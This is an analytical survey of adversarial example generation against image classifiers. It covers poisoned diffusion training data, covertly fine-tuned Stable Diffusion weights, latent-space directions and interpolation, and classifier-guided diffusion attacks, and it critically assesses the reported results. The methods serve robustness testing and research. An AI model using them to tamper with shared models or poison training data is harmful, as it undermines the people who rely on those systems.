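Drawing from the prior would raise two difficulties. First, the decoder takes no class label, so a random draw would have no intended label. An attacker could decode the same $z$ with the original decoder and use that image's class, much as AT-GAN pairs its images. Second, the retrained decoder learns only from latent vectors that the encoder produces. Derui Wang and colleagues suspect that their CIFAR-10 encodings lie further from a standard Gaussian than their MNIST encodings, so draws from the prior may work less well on CIFAR-10.

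### Adversarial weights in diffusion models

A generator can also become adversarial through its training data alone. In *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens, Higham and Higham ran PGD on the 60,000 MNIST training images. They kept the 51,918 altered images that fooled their classifier and trained a diffusion model on them with the original labels. The classifier gave 93.6% of 1,000 new samples a label other than the intended one, including all of the intended 9s. For a diffusion model trained on clean digits, the figure was 0.5%.

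This model has no attack term and never receives a gradient from the classifier. It learns to reproduce what the altered images have in common, and the errors it causes resemble those caused by PGD. For each digit, the correlation between the two patterns of wrong answers was between 0.79 and 0.98. The generated digits should stay recognisable because the training images were real digits with limited changes, although Beerens and colleagues didn't have people label the generated ones.

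Replacing only part of the training set, in steps of 20%, lowered the classifier's accuracy on the generated digits roughly in proportion to the share replaced. Someone who secretly alters a fifth of the training images could therefore make about a fifth of the generator's output adversarial without tampering with the generator directly.

Training a large diffusion model from scratch is expensive, so *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* (Beerens and Higham, 2025) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion v2 instead. The fine-tuned weights $\theta$ must stay close to the original weights $\theta_0$, with $\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2\le 0.05$, and the method pulls them back to this limit if an update exceeds it. The early sampling steps settle an image's shape and content, so only the last 10 of 20 steps contribute gradients for the attack.

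They fine-tuned a separate model for each of ten ImageNet classes, aiming to make an Inception-v3 classifier misclassify generated images of that class without affecting its accuracy on the other nine. On average, accuracy on the attacked class fell from 83% to 58%, but the drop varied widely between classes. Accuracy fell from 90% to 3% on tench, a fish, and from 98% to 28% on English springer spaniels. It fell only from 100% to 98% on French horns, although those images changed more than those of any other class.

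The misclassification "at a high rate" described in the abstract holds for only some of the classes. The classes also had different error rates before any attack. The classifier recognised just 42% of the cassette players from the original model, so more than half of those images already counted as failures. Beerens and Higham describe the altered model's images as indistinguishable from the original model's, based on their own inspection and automatic measures, but they didn't ask other people to label the images.

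The security risk they describe is that someone downloads a tampered model and uses it normally. Sampling needs no special input or extra step, so the way the model runs would not reveal the change.

### When a simulator decides what counts as a failure

In tests of self-driving cars, a simulator can show whether an input caused a failure, so nobody has to label the inputs. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model to generate sensor errors that make a simulated car collide at a crossroads. Each input is a series of 23 errors in the measured position and speed of another car. Collisions are rare under the Gaussian prior. When the other car came from the south, 707 million random simulations produced 1,028 collisions.

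With so few collisions to learn from, the model works towards them through near misses:

1. Draw sensor errors from the prior, simulate the drive and record the smallest distance between the two cars.
2. Train the diffusion model on all of these errors, giving it the distance as a condition, and set a cut-off that only the closest tenth of the drives fall below.
3. Ask the model for errors that lead to distances below the cut-off and simulate them.
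4. Add the results to the collection, reset the cut-off to the closest tenth of the new drives and train only on the errors in the collection that fall below it. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the cut-off stops falling or reaches zero.

The falling cut-off works like the levels in multilevel splitting, except that the researchers train the generator further at each level. For cars from the south, training took about five rounds and 16 hours on one graphics card.

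The generated errors also have to be plausible, since a large enough sensor error could make almost any car crash. The loop selects only by distance, so the researchers check plausibility separately. They compare the generated collisions with those from the random simulations, measuring how closely the generated ones match the common kinds and how much of the full range they cover.

*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) compresses a diffusion model that needs 1,000 steps per sample into a smaller one that needs a single step. The smaller model is trained to imitate the larger one's samples and to fool a discriminator that compares the two. The car can then sample possible failures while it drives and plan a route that avoids them.

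Other recent generators still start from an existing input. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* trains a type of VAE together with discriminators, one of which compares altered latent vectors with those of the original images. *GENADA* (2026) attacks classifiers of time series, such as sensor readings. In one version, the researchers run a slow gradient attack once on a training set, store the changes it makes, and train a small generator to reproduce them. Each new attack then takes one forward pass and no further gradients from the classifier, but the generator can only change a given series and can't create one from a random latent vector.

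## Controlling what is generated with latent arithmetic and directions

Retraining can make most of a generator's samples fool the target classifier, but it doesn't control what each sample looks like. A tester may suspect a specific weakness, such as a face classifier failing when people smile or a digit classifier failing on slanted digits. The tester can check this with latent arithmetic, which adds the same vector to the latent vectors of many generated inputs to make roughly the same visible change to each input.

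### Adding and subtracting latent vectors

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried latent arithmetic on a GAN trained on about 350,000 pictures of faces. They took latent vectors that decode to smiling women, subtracted those for neutral-faced women, and added those for neutral-faced men. The result decoded to a smiling man. The idea comes from research on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies closest to "queen". The same arithmetic on pixels gave only a noisy overlap, because the faces don't line up.

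With one example of each kind the results were unstable, and with an average of three they became consistent. Radford and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the lengths of the vectors probably account for much of it. For a standard Gaussian prior with $d=100$, ordinary draws have a length close to 10. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent draws, each entry of $a-b+c$ has a variance of 3, because subtracting an independent variable adds its variance. So

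$$\|a-b+c\| \approx \sqrt{3\cdot 100} \approx 17.3,$$

far outside anything the generator met in training. Averaging $n$ examples of each kind divides the variance by $n$. With $n=3$ the variance is back to 1 and the length to 10. The prior in the 2015 experiments was uniform, not Gaussian, but the ratios are the same for any prior with independent entries of mean zero.

If one smiling woman has long hair and one neutral woman has short hair, the difference between their latent vectors includes hair length as well as the smile. Averaging $n$ examples of each keeps what the examples share and shrinks the incidental parts by a factor of $\sqrt n$.

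A tester wants varied faces, so it is better to average only the difference and add it to a fresh draw $z$ than to average every term. If every term were averaged over 100 examples of each kind, the incidental part of the sum would have a length of only 1.7, and the generator would draw something close to an average face every time. With a fresh draw and $n$ examples of each kind, the sum without its shared part has a length of about $\sqrt{100\,(1+2/n)}$, which is 12.9 for three examples and 10.1 for a hundred. In their experiment on pose, Radford and colleagues made a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right, added different amounts of it to fresh random draws, and reliably turned the faces.

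### Interpolation

Interpolating between two latent vectors gives a vector that is too short. Each entry of the midpoint $(a+b)/2$ has a variance of one half, so the midpoint's length is about 7.1. White (2016) points out in *Sampling Generative Networks* that this is more than four standard deviations below the usual length. Fewer than one ordinary draw in 100,000 is that short.

White's remedy is spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line:

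$$\mathrm{slerp}(a,b;t)=\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,a+\frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,b.$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Independent draws in 100 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so halfway along the arc both weights are about 0.71, instead of 0.5 on a straight line, and the vector's length is $\sqrt{0.5\cdot 100+0.5\cdot 100}=10$. In White's GAN examples, the middle images were weak on the straight line but not on the arc.

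Interpolating along an arc corrects the latent vector's length, but it doesn't ensure that an in-between image has a clear label. Radford and colleagues interpolated between random latent vectors of a GAN trained on bedrooms. Every image along the way could pass for a bedroom, although in one series what looks like a television slowly turns into a window. A room classifier that labelled the halfway image "kitchen" would be wrong, but an object classifier that labelled it "window" might be giving as good an answer as anyone could.

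### Finding a latent direction

A latent direction is a vector $n$, usually scaled to length 1, that changes one property of the generated input:

$$z' = z+\alpha n.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses the change. Subtracting the average latent vector of images without a property from the average of images with it gives an estimate of the property's direction, but isolating the property takes more examples than producing one picture that shows it. Suppose that a generator with 100 latent dimensions draws a smile whenever $n\cdot z>0$. The average latent vector for smiling images then lies 1.6 further along $n$ than the average for the others. With three random examples of each kind, the incidental differences have a length of about 8, and the estimated direction is 79 degrees away from $n$. With 1,000 of each kind, the angle falls to about 16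 degrees. Three examples were enough for Radford and colleagues probably because they picked clear ones and only needed to produce a smiling man, with no restriction on his other features.

More examples don't help if the property is correlated with another one in the data. White computed a smile vector from encoded photographs in CelebA and found that removing a smile also made the face more masculine. In this dataset, 53% of the women and 40% of the men smile. (White's text gives 58% and 42%, but those are the shares of women and men in the data.) Women therefore make up 65% of the smiling faces and 52% of the others. If properties add up in latent space, the smile vector includes about 13% of the vector that turns a man into a woman, which is the difference between these two shares.

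White corrected this by repeating images until the dataset was balanced across both properties. The overlap was larger for smiles and open mouths. Of the smiling faces, 75% have an open mouth, compared with 23% of other faces, so by the same calculation an unbalanced smile vector contains about half of the open-mouth vector. After balancing, White could apply the smile and open-mouth vectors separately.

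Balancing requires labels for the second property, and CelebA has none for brightness. White's vector for removing blur also brightened the pictures, apparently because the labellers tended to call dark photographs blurry. White avoided human labels by blurring a large set of photographs with a filter, encoding both versions and taking the difference between the two averages. This works for any property that a program can add to an image.

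A linear classifier also gives a direction. The tester draws several thousand latent vectors, decodes them, labels each result for the property, and fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w\cdot z+b$ is positive when the property is present. The direction is $n=w/\|w\|$. In the example where the smile depends only on $n\cdot z$, this direction agrees with the difference of averages, given enough draws from the prior. The two can disagree when the latent vectors come from encoded photographs. If smiles and gender are correlated in the photographs but only one coordinate determines the smile, the difference of averages mixes the two attributes, while a fitted classifier can put all its weight on that coordinate.

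Radford and colleagues applied a linear classifier to the generator's internal activations instead of its latent vectors. They marked 52 windows by hand in 150 generated bedroom images, fitted a logistic regression that predicted from one layer's activations whether a location was part of a window, and switched off the 200 feature maps with positive weights. The generator mostly stopped producing windows and replaced them with doors or mirrors, so a tester who removes one object this way may add another.

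Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without needing labels. People then look at how each direction changes the images. Latent vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian prior vary equally in all directions, so the method finds no useful directions there. A tester has to apply it to vectors that the generator has already transformed, such as StyleGAN's intermediate vector $w$, or to encoded images. The directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect a classifier's output.

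### Models trained to separate properties

A beta-VAE tries to make a search for directions unnecessary by giving each property its own entry of the latent vector, which researchers call disentanglement. It multiplies the KL term in the VAE's objective by a factor $\beta>1$. Every entry that carries information about the image adds to this term, so a larger $\beta$ makes each one more expensive. The encoder then keeps only entries that improve the reconstruction a good deal, and these tend to correspond to separate factors. The price is a worse reconstruction, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, note. (This is Shuo Wang, who did not work on AT-GAN.)

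The model adds a penalty on total correlation, $\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\big)$, which is zero exactly when the entries of the latent vector $z$ are independent. During training, an additional classifier learns to predict the image's class from $z$, and the encoder learns to prevent this, so that the entries describe features that all classes share. To reduce blur, the model compares images using features from a GAN's discriminator rather than pixel by pixel.

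Latent entries can be independent without being meaningful to people. Shuo Wang and colleagues selected 11 of the 20 entries in their MNIST model as meaningful, including thickness, rotation, horizontal scale and the bend in a horizontal stroke.

### Holding another property fixed

When two directions $n_1$ and $n_2$ of length 1 overlap, a projection removes the overlap:

$$n_1' = \frac{n_1-(n_1\cdot n_2)\,n_2}{\|n_1-(n_1\cdot n_2)\,n_2\|}.$$

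Since $n_1'\cdot n_2=0$, a step along $n_1'$ does not change $n_2\cdot z$. To hold several properties fixed, the tester subtracts from $n_1$ its projection onto the span of their directions. If the generator has no class input, the tester can include among these a direction that separates the intended class from the class closest to it.

The more $n_1$ and $n_2$ overlap, the less of $n_1$ remains after the projection. If $n_1\cdot n_2=0.8$, a step along $n_1'$ changes the first property's score only 0.6 times as much as a step of the same length along $n_1$. The tester then needs a step of 5 along $n_1'$ to match a step of 3 along $n_1$, and the longer step moves $z$ further from ordinary draws. The projection keeps only the linear score $n_2\cdot z$ fixed, so the visible second property may still change if that score describes it poorly.

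### Learning which property a classifier depends on

With a set of directions, a tester can look for the property behind an error:

1. Draw a latent vector $z$ and check that the classifier gives the decoded input its true label.
2. Raise $\alpha$ in small steps, in both senses of a direction $n$, until the prediction changes or $\alpha$ reaches a limit.
3. Ask people whether the changed input still has the same true label.
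4. Repeat this for many latent vectors and several directions, and record how often and how early each direction causes an error.

A latent direction, such as one that adds a smile, should be compared with random directions of the same length, because a large enough step in almost any direction may change a prediction. If adding smiles causes errors on 20% of faces and random directions cause errors on 18%, most of the errors aren't specific to smiles.

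An entangled direction, which changes more than one attribute at once, can make a classifier test misleading. For example, removing a smile with White's uncorrected smile vector also makes a CelebA face more masculine. If a gender classifier then changes its label from "female" to "male", it may appear to depend on smiles, but the new label could be correct.

Shuo Wang and colleagues searched one entry of the latent vector at a time, starting from encoded real images instead of draws from the prior. Their search tries random changes to the entry within a gradually growing range. It accepts a result only if at least 10% of the changes in the range fool the classifier and the image stays similar enough to the original. Against a LeNet with 99.1% accuracy on MNIST, the search succeeded for more than 80% of images when limited to a given entry, and for up to 100% when it could choose the entry.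 A simplified version of Zhao and colleagues' search, which randomly changes the whole latent vector, never met the 10% threshold. Neither method succeeded with a 50% threshold.

Nobody checked the true labels, and changing some of the properties could change the true label. In one of the main examples, changing the bend in the horizontal stroke of a 7 changes LeNet's answer. That stroke is most of what distinguishes a 7 from a 1. The paper describes the aim of the digit example as fooling both the classifier and people, but if people also read the new digit as a 1, the classifier has made no error.

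For faces, the method uses a code of 256 grids of 64 by 64 numbers and treats each grid as one entry. Four of these grids controlled lighting, smile, beard and age. The altered faces had a structural similarity to the originals of 32, compared with 84 for digits, on a scale where 100 means identical images. The target model, which recognised people's identities, was only 81.3% accurate before any attack.

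### Moving towards another class

A tester can move a latent vector towards an example of a different class instead of testing one property after another. This needs no labelled properties and quickly changes the prediction, but it also moves the image towards a different true label.

Weissl and colleagues do this from a sampled latent vector in their tool Mimicry, which uses StyleGAN. The generator feeds a copy of its intermediate vector $w$ to each of its layers. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers mostly control shape and perspective, the next four texture and finer structure, and the last ones colour. Mimicry looks up the classifier's second most likely class for the sampled image, samples a vector of that class and mixes the two separately in each layer $l$:

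$$w'_l=\kappa_l\,w^{\text{start}}_l+(1-\kappa_l)\,w^{\text{target}}_l.$$

A genetic algorithm adjusts the weights $\kappa_l$ until the classifier assigns about equal probabilities to the two classes. A second objective favours sets of weights that differ from earlier ones. Each search is limited to 15,000 predictions, and the tool has access only to the classifier's output probabilities. The weights show whether a change in shape or colour made the probabilities about equal, but this is less specific than a direction for a named property would be.

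Weissl and colleagues compared Mimicry with tools including SINVAD, which starts from a real image. For each dataset, about 20 people looked at ten images from each tool and ticked every class they recognised.

| Dataset | Tool | Starting class recognised | Target class recognised | Any class recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 46% | 42% | 97% |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 36% | 27% | 79% |
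| SVHN | Mimicry | 24% | 33% | 87% |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 13% | 23% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 47% | 9% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | SINVAD | 26% | 12% | 59% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Mimicry | 19% | 6% | 71% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | SINVAD | 24% | 6% | 71% |

On MNIST, people were as divided as the classifier, so a tie between the two classes was a reasonable answer. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was also close to a tie, but people recognised the starting class five times as often as the target class. These images are closer to real errors than the MNIST images, although ten images are too few to say how common this is. On ImageNet, people often recognised a class that was neither the start nor the target.

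Weissl and colleagues call the last column validity. If validity instead means that the true label matches the intended one, the relevant column is the one for the starting class, where Mimicry stays below 50% on every dataset. Mimicry looks for inputs near the decision boundary, so these low figures are not a failure by its own standard, but such inputs may have no clear true label, as with SINVAD. DeepJanus, which alters a vector drawing of a real digit instead of a latent vector, kept the starting class more often on MNIST, at 69%.

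Two related methods start from real images. ARGUS, the method in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, encodes an image and an image of another class, and mixes them in a straight line:

$$z_{\text{new}}=(1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{start}}+\lambda\,z_{\text{other}}.$$

Its generator is a vector-quantised VAE, which replaces each part of the mixture with the nearest vector from a learned list before decoding. This keeps the mixture close to codes the decoder was trained on, so the loss of length that comes from averaging two Gaussian latents matters less. However, such a model has no Gaussian prior, so sampling from it would require a separate model of which codes occur together.

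| Share of the other image, $\lambda$ | LeNet-5 on MNIST, misclassified | Similarity to the original | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, misclassified | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.9% | 0.99 | 36.6% | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 31.3% | 0.91 | 49.2% | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 43.8% | 0.88 | 62.8% | 0.58 |

The similarity measure compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. Each rate comes from only ten original images, with 30,000 mixtures of each, so the reported success on 100% of originals means all ten. Ten students also ranked and scored the results by how closely they resembled the originals, but nobody asked them which class the results showed.

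A rising error rate in such a table is hard to interpret because the true label changes somewhere between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$, and the misclassifications counted beyond that point aren't errors. At $\lambda=1$ the decoder would produce the other image, so almost every prediction would differ from the original label and almost all would be right. At $\lambda=0.1$, with a similarity of 0.99, most of the digits probably keep their label. It is much less certain that most ImageNet images keep theirs at $\lambda=0.3$.

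LATTE, by Duan and colleagues, works on the same kind of code. It divides the line from a real image to an "anchor" of another class into ten steps and takes three of them by default. Duan and colleagues used features from DINOv2, a separate image network, to measure how far the results drifted. On MNIST the average drift was 0.11 after three steps and about 0.29 after five, while the number of changed predictions began to level off around the third or fourth step. Past the fifth, the images increasingly resembled the anchor. On LeNet-4, Mimicry changed 2,451 predictions with a drift of 0.16, while LATTE changed 2,982. But Mimicry looks for ties, and the number of changed predictions doesn't measure how well it finds them.

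A small drift doesn't prove that the label is unchanged, either. Changing a few pixels to close the top of a 4 turns it into a 9, and a network trained on photographs may respond almost identically to both images.

Upadhyay and Mukherjee (2020), in *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning*, also encode a real image, but they move its latent vector towards a whole class instead of one example. Their generator is JointVAE, a variant of the beta-VAE with continuous and discrete latent variables. They compute the mean and spread of each class's latent vectors and use a substitute classifier to find the second most likely class for the image. A small network then selects a vector from that class's distribution, and they add it to the image's own vector with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The training loss favours equal probabilities for the two classes and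 an image close to the original.

The attack fooled adversarially trained classifiers for about 50% of images on MNIST, 46% on CelebA and 80% on SVHN. The paper lists PGD success rates of 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5%, but it appears to have swapped the last two, since Song and colleagues reported 20.5% for CelebA and 59.9% for SVHN. With the corrected figures, the attack had a higher success rate than PGD on all three datasets, but unlike PGD, it did not limit how much each pixel could change.

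A more serious doubt is that many of the digits decoded with no weight on the original latent vector could simply belong to the rival class. On MNIST the success rate was about 30% with $\alpha=0.6$ and reached 50% with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$. In the paper's formula, $\alpha$ is the weight of the original latent vector, so at $\alpha=0$ the decoder receives a vector from the rival class, and the original influences the result only through the small network and its loss. Upadhyay and Mukherjee show human labels for the examples in their figures but give no rate for the whole set.

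### Where latent arithmetic breaks down

A direction describes a generator accurately only near the point where it applies. For a small step,

$$g(z+\alpha n)\approx g(z)+\alpha\,J(z)\,n,$$

where the matrix $J(z)$ contains the rates at which each pixel changes with each latent entry. $J$ depends on $z$, so the same $n$ can do different things to different images. A direction that bends the horizontal stroke of a 7 has no such stroke to bend in a 0.

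Shuo Wang and colleagues tested whether latent changes are universal, meaning that a change that fools a classifier on one digit also fools it on others. They found a change to one latent entry that made the classifier misread one digit, then applied it to 100 other digits of the same class. More than 70% of such changes fooled the classifier on about a fifth of the other digits, while changes to the whole latent vector generally fooled it on less than a tenth. Single-entry changes therefore worked on more digits, but still failed on about four out of five. The property may have changed less in those digits, or the classifier may have been further from an error to begin with. Telling these apart would require measuring the property in each decoded image.

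Large steps also take the latent vector outside the region on which the generator was trained, and the vector's length is a poor way to detect this. Under a standard Gaussian prior, $n\cdot z$ is itself a standard normal variable for any $n$ of length 1. A step of $\alpha=3$ from a typical draw in 100 dimensions raises the length from 10 to just 10.4, but only one draw in 740 lies that far along $n$. It is therefore safer to limit $n\cdot z'$, for example to values between $-2$ and 2, as truncation does for single entries. Shuo Wang and colleagues tried values from $-10$ to 10 for single entries. In a latent space of 20 dimensions, setting one entry to 10 more than doubles the typical length of the vector, and the decoder's output becomes unreliable.

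Some testers may want to scale $z'$ back to its old length. This helps with the sum $a-b+c$, where all entries are too large. After a long step in one direction, however, it also moves the image's other properties towards the average, while the tester believes that only one has changed. For example, a step of 10 raises the length from 10 to 14.1, and scaling it back multiplies every other coordinate by 0.71.

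Even a vector that looks ordinary by every such measure can fall into one of the gaps that training images leave in the prior, which White calls dead zones. White avoids them by encoding many images that the model hasn't trained on and staying close to their latent vectors. A tester with an encoder can check $z'$ with little computation by measuring the distance to its nearest encoded neighbour. A strict limit on this distance would discard broken images, but also the unfamiliar ones on which a classifier is most likely to fail.

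## Generating adversarial images from noise with diffusion models

A diffusion model builds an image over dozens or hundreds of small steps, so an attacker can steer the image towards a classifier error while it is forming. By contrast, an attacker searching a GAN's latent space has to change the latent vector and decode it again.

### From noise to image

During training, the model sees images with known amounts of noise. If $x_0$ is a training image and $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, the version at step $t$ is

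$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

The fixed number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last step, $T$, so $x_T$ is practically pure noise. A network $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)$ learns to predict $\varepsilon$ from the noisy image.

Sampling runs the other way:

1. Draw $x_T$ from $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$.
2. Predict the noise $\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)$ and solve the equation above for an estimate of the finished image, $\hat x_0=(x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$.
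3. Put a little less of the same noise back: $x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left.

The early estimates $\hat x_0$ are blurry because many different images could have produced the same noisy input, and they sharpen as the noise decreases. This version of the sampler, called DDIM, adds no randomness during sampling, so the starting noise determines the image. The older DDPM sampler adds new Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at each step, so the same $x_T$ can lead to different images.

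With DDIM, $x_T$ is the latent vector and the whole chain of steps is the generator. But $x_T$ is as large as the image, so an MNIST model has 784 latent entries, while a GAN might have 100. Stable Diffusion reduces computation by running the steps on a compressed code, which a VAE decoder then turns into an image, but the code for a 512 by 512 pixel image still has 16,384 numbers.

### What the larger latent changes

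Gradient search over $x_T$ backpropagates through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* describes two ways to reduce this. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others. The skip gradient multiplies the classifier's gradient at the finished image by a constant and applies it directly to $x_T$, without backpropagating through the denoising steps. The paper also shows that a small change to the starting noise, especially an adversarial one, can produce a visibly different image.

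Latent arithmetic is less reliable in the high-dimensional noise space of a diffusion model. In 16,384 dimensions, random draws have a length of about 128, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The midpoint of two draws has a length of about 90.5, which is 53 standard deviations too short, compared with four in 100 dimensions. Interpolating along an arc corrects the length, but each entry of $x_T$ corresponds to a location in the image rather than a property such as age, so adding the same vector to many starting noises has no dependable common effect. Attackers can instead look for latent directions inside the denoising network. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, lists an attack that changes several attributes through the network's internal "h-space". Changing the text prompt is often simpler.

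### Adding the target classifier's gradient

The finished image should look like class $y$ to people while the target classifier $f$ answers $y'$. The sampler handles the two requirements separately.

Conditioning on the class or on a text prompt takes care of $y$. The network predicts the noise once with the condition and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)+w\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)\big],\qquad w>1.$$

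This is called classifier-free guidance because it needs no separate classifier. Each step moves the image towards what the diffusion model has learned about class $y$.

The classifier's gradient takes care of $y'$. Suppose that the DDPM sampler is about to draw $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. The attacker multiplies this density by $f(y'\mid x)^s$, which favours images that $f$ assigns to $y'$. If $\log f$ is roughly linear near $\mu$, with gradient $h$, the exponent becomes

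$$-\frac{\|x-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+s\,h\cdot(x-\mu)=-\frac{\|x-\mu-\sigma_t^2 s\,h\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{const}.$$

This is the same Gaussian with its mean shifted by $\sigma_t^2 s\,h$, so the guided update is

$$x_{t-1}^{*}=x_{t-1}+\sigma_t^2\,s\,\nabla\log f(y'\mid x_{t-1}).$$

DDIM has $\sigma_t=0$, which would remove the shift. There the attacker subtracts $s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla\log f(y'\mid x_t)$ from the predicted noise.

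After each push, the next denoising step pulls the image back towards class $y$ and removes part of the change. The changes that remain fit the diffusion model's distribution for class $y$ but make the classifier $f$ predict $y'$. Such images exist only because $f$ makes mistakes. With a perfect classifier, strong guidance could only produce a real $y'$ or an unrecognisable image.

The target classifier $f$ has usually not been trained on noisy images, so its gradient is of little use in the early steps. Ordinary classifier guidance avoids this problem by using a classifier trained on noisy inputs, as Lu explains, but an attacker needs the gradient of $f$ itself. The attacker can wait until the image is nearly clean before using the gradient, or give $f$ the estimate $\hat x_0$ of the clean image instead of $x_t$.

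### AdvDiff

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, combine guidance at each step with changes to the starting noise. After generating an image $x_0$, they compute the classifier's gradient there, update

$$x_T\leftarrow x_T+\bar\sigma_T^2\,a\,\nabla_{x_0}\log f(y'\mid x_0),$$

and generate again, for up to 10 rounds on MNIST and 5 on ImageNet. Here $a$ sets the strength and $\bar\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the noise at the last step.

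The derivation approximates $\log f$ by a straight line near the finished image but applies the result at pure noise, which is far from that image, so the update is a heuristic, much like the skip gradient. It can still help, since every round ends by checking whether the new image fools the classifier. Dai and colleagues found that guidance at each step already fooled the classifier most of the time and that too many rounds made the images worse.

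On MNIST, AdvDiff fooled an adversarially trained LeNet-5 88.6% of the time, compared with 79.4% for GAN latent search and 25.6% for PGD. People also noticed the wrong digit less often in AdvDiff's images than in those from GAN search. The ImageNet images below all target a ResNet-50. The transfer columns show how often they also fooled Inception-v3 and ViT-B, a transformer that reads an image as a sequence of patches. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the features of generated and real images, and a lower score is better.

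| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | Transfer to Inception-v3 | Transfer to ViT-B | FID before attack | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent search in BigGAN | 96.8% | 81.5% | 35.3% | 30.1% | 19.3 | 25.4 |
| AdvDiff, chosen wrong class | 99.8% | 92.4% | 14.9% | 17.8% | 12.3 | 16.2 |
| AdvDiff, any wrong class | 99.5% | 94.5% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 12.3 | 22.8 |

AdvDiff's images are better mainly because its generator is better. When targeting a chosen wrong class, AdvDiff and latent search in BigGAN each raised FID by about 31%. The Inception Score fell much less for AdvDiff, by 10% compared with 48% for the GAN. Part of that gap is probably because images that fool the Inception network used to compute the score lower it, and AdvDiff's targeted images fooled Inception-v3 less than half as often as the GAN's.

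The untargeted version pushes the image away from $y$ instead of towards $y'$. It transfers much better, but FID nearly doubles.

### NatADiff and the boundary between classes

Collins, French and colleagues (2025) argue in *NatADiff* that guidance of this kind mostly produces the familiar small perturbations. Adversarial pockets lie very close to ordinary images, so the easiest compromise between the diffusion model and the classifier is an ordinary image with a faint pattern on it. The images they generated with and without guidance hardly differed.

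They wanted errors like those classifiers make on untouched photographs, which often come from misleading context. In one example, a ResNet-50 labels a school bus beside snowbanks a snowplow, and the gradient for "snowplow" is concentrated on the bus and the snow. NatADiff therefore steers the image towards the region where the two classes meet. Besides the prompt for $y$, the network receives a prompt naming both classes, such as "banana and burger". Let $v_y$ be the difference that the prompt for $y$ makes to the predicted noise, and $v_{y\cap y'}$ the difference that the double prompt makes. The sampler uses

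$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)+(1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_y+\mu\,\rho\,v_{y\cap y'}$$

and then adds the classifier's gradient. With the chosen $\mu=0.2$ and $\omega=\rho=7.5$, the prompt for the true class gets a weight of 6 and the double prompt 1.5.

The method also runs the classifier on several transformed copies of $\hat x_0$ and averages the outputs, which cancels faint patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. In part of the sampling, it adds noise back and repeats the step ("time travel") so that the diffusion model can repair damage. If the image still fails to fool the classifier, the method raises the guidance strength and tries again, up to five times in all.

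Each row below describes images generated to attack a ResNet-50. A random target is any wrong class, while a similar target is the class whose name is closest in meaning to the true one. "Plain guidance" is AdvDiff's kind of guidance, run on the same Stable Diffusion 1.5 model as NatADiff.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Average over eight other networks | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on photographs | 99.4% | 7.3% | – |
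| Plain guidance, random target | 99.6% | 31.4% | 48.9 |
| NatADiff, random target | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 |
| Plain guidance, similar target | 99.9% | 38.9% | 50.2 |
| NatADiff, similar target | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 |

NatADiff transfers 20 to 25 percentage points better than plain guidance. With random targets, most of that gain comes from the supporting changes rather than the boundary term. With the boundary term switched off ($\mu=0$), transfer to the eight other networks already averaged 46.7%. Raising $\mu$ to 0.2 added only about 5 points. At $\mu=0.5$ the average reached 65.9%, but some images showed both objects or only the wrong one.

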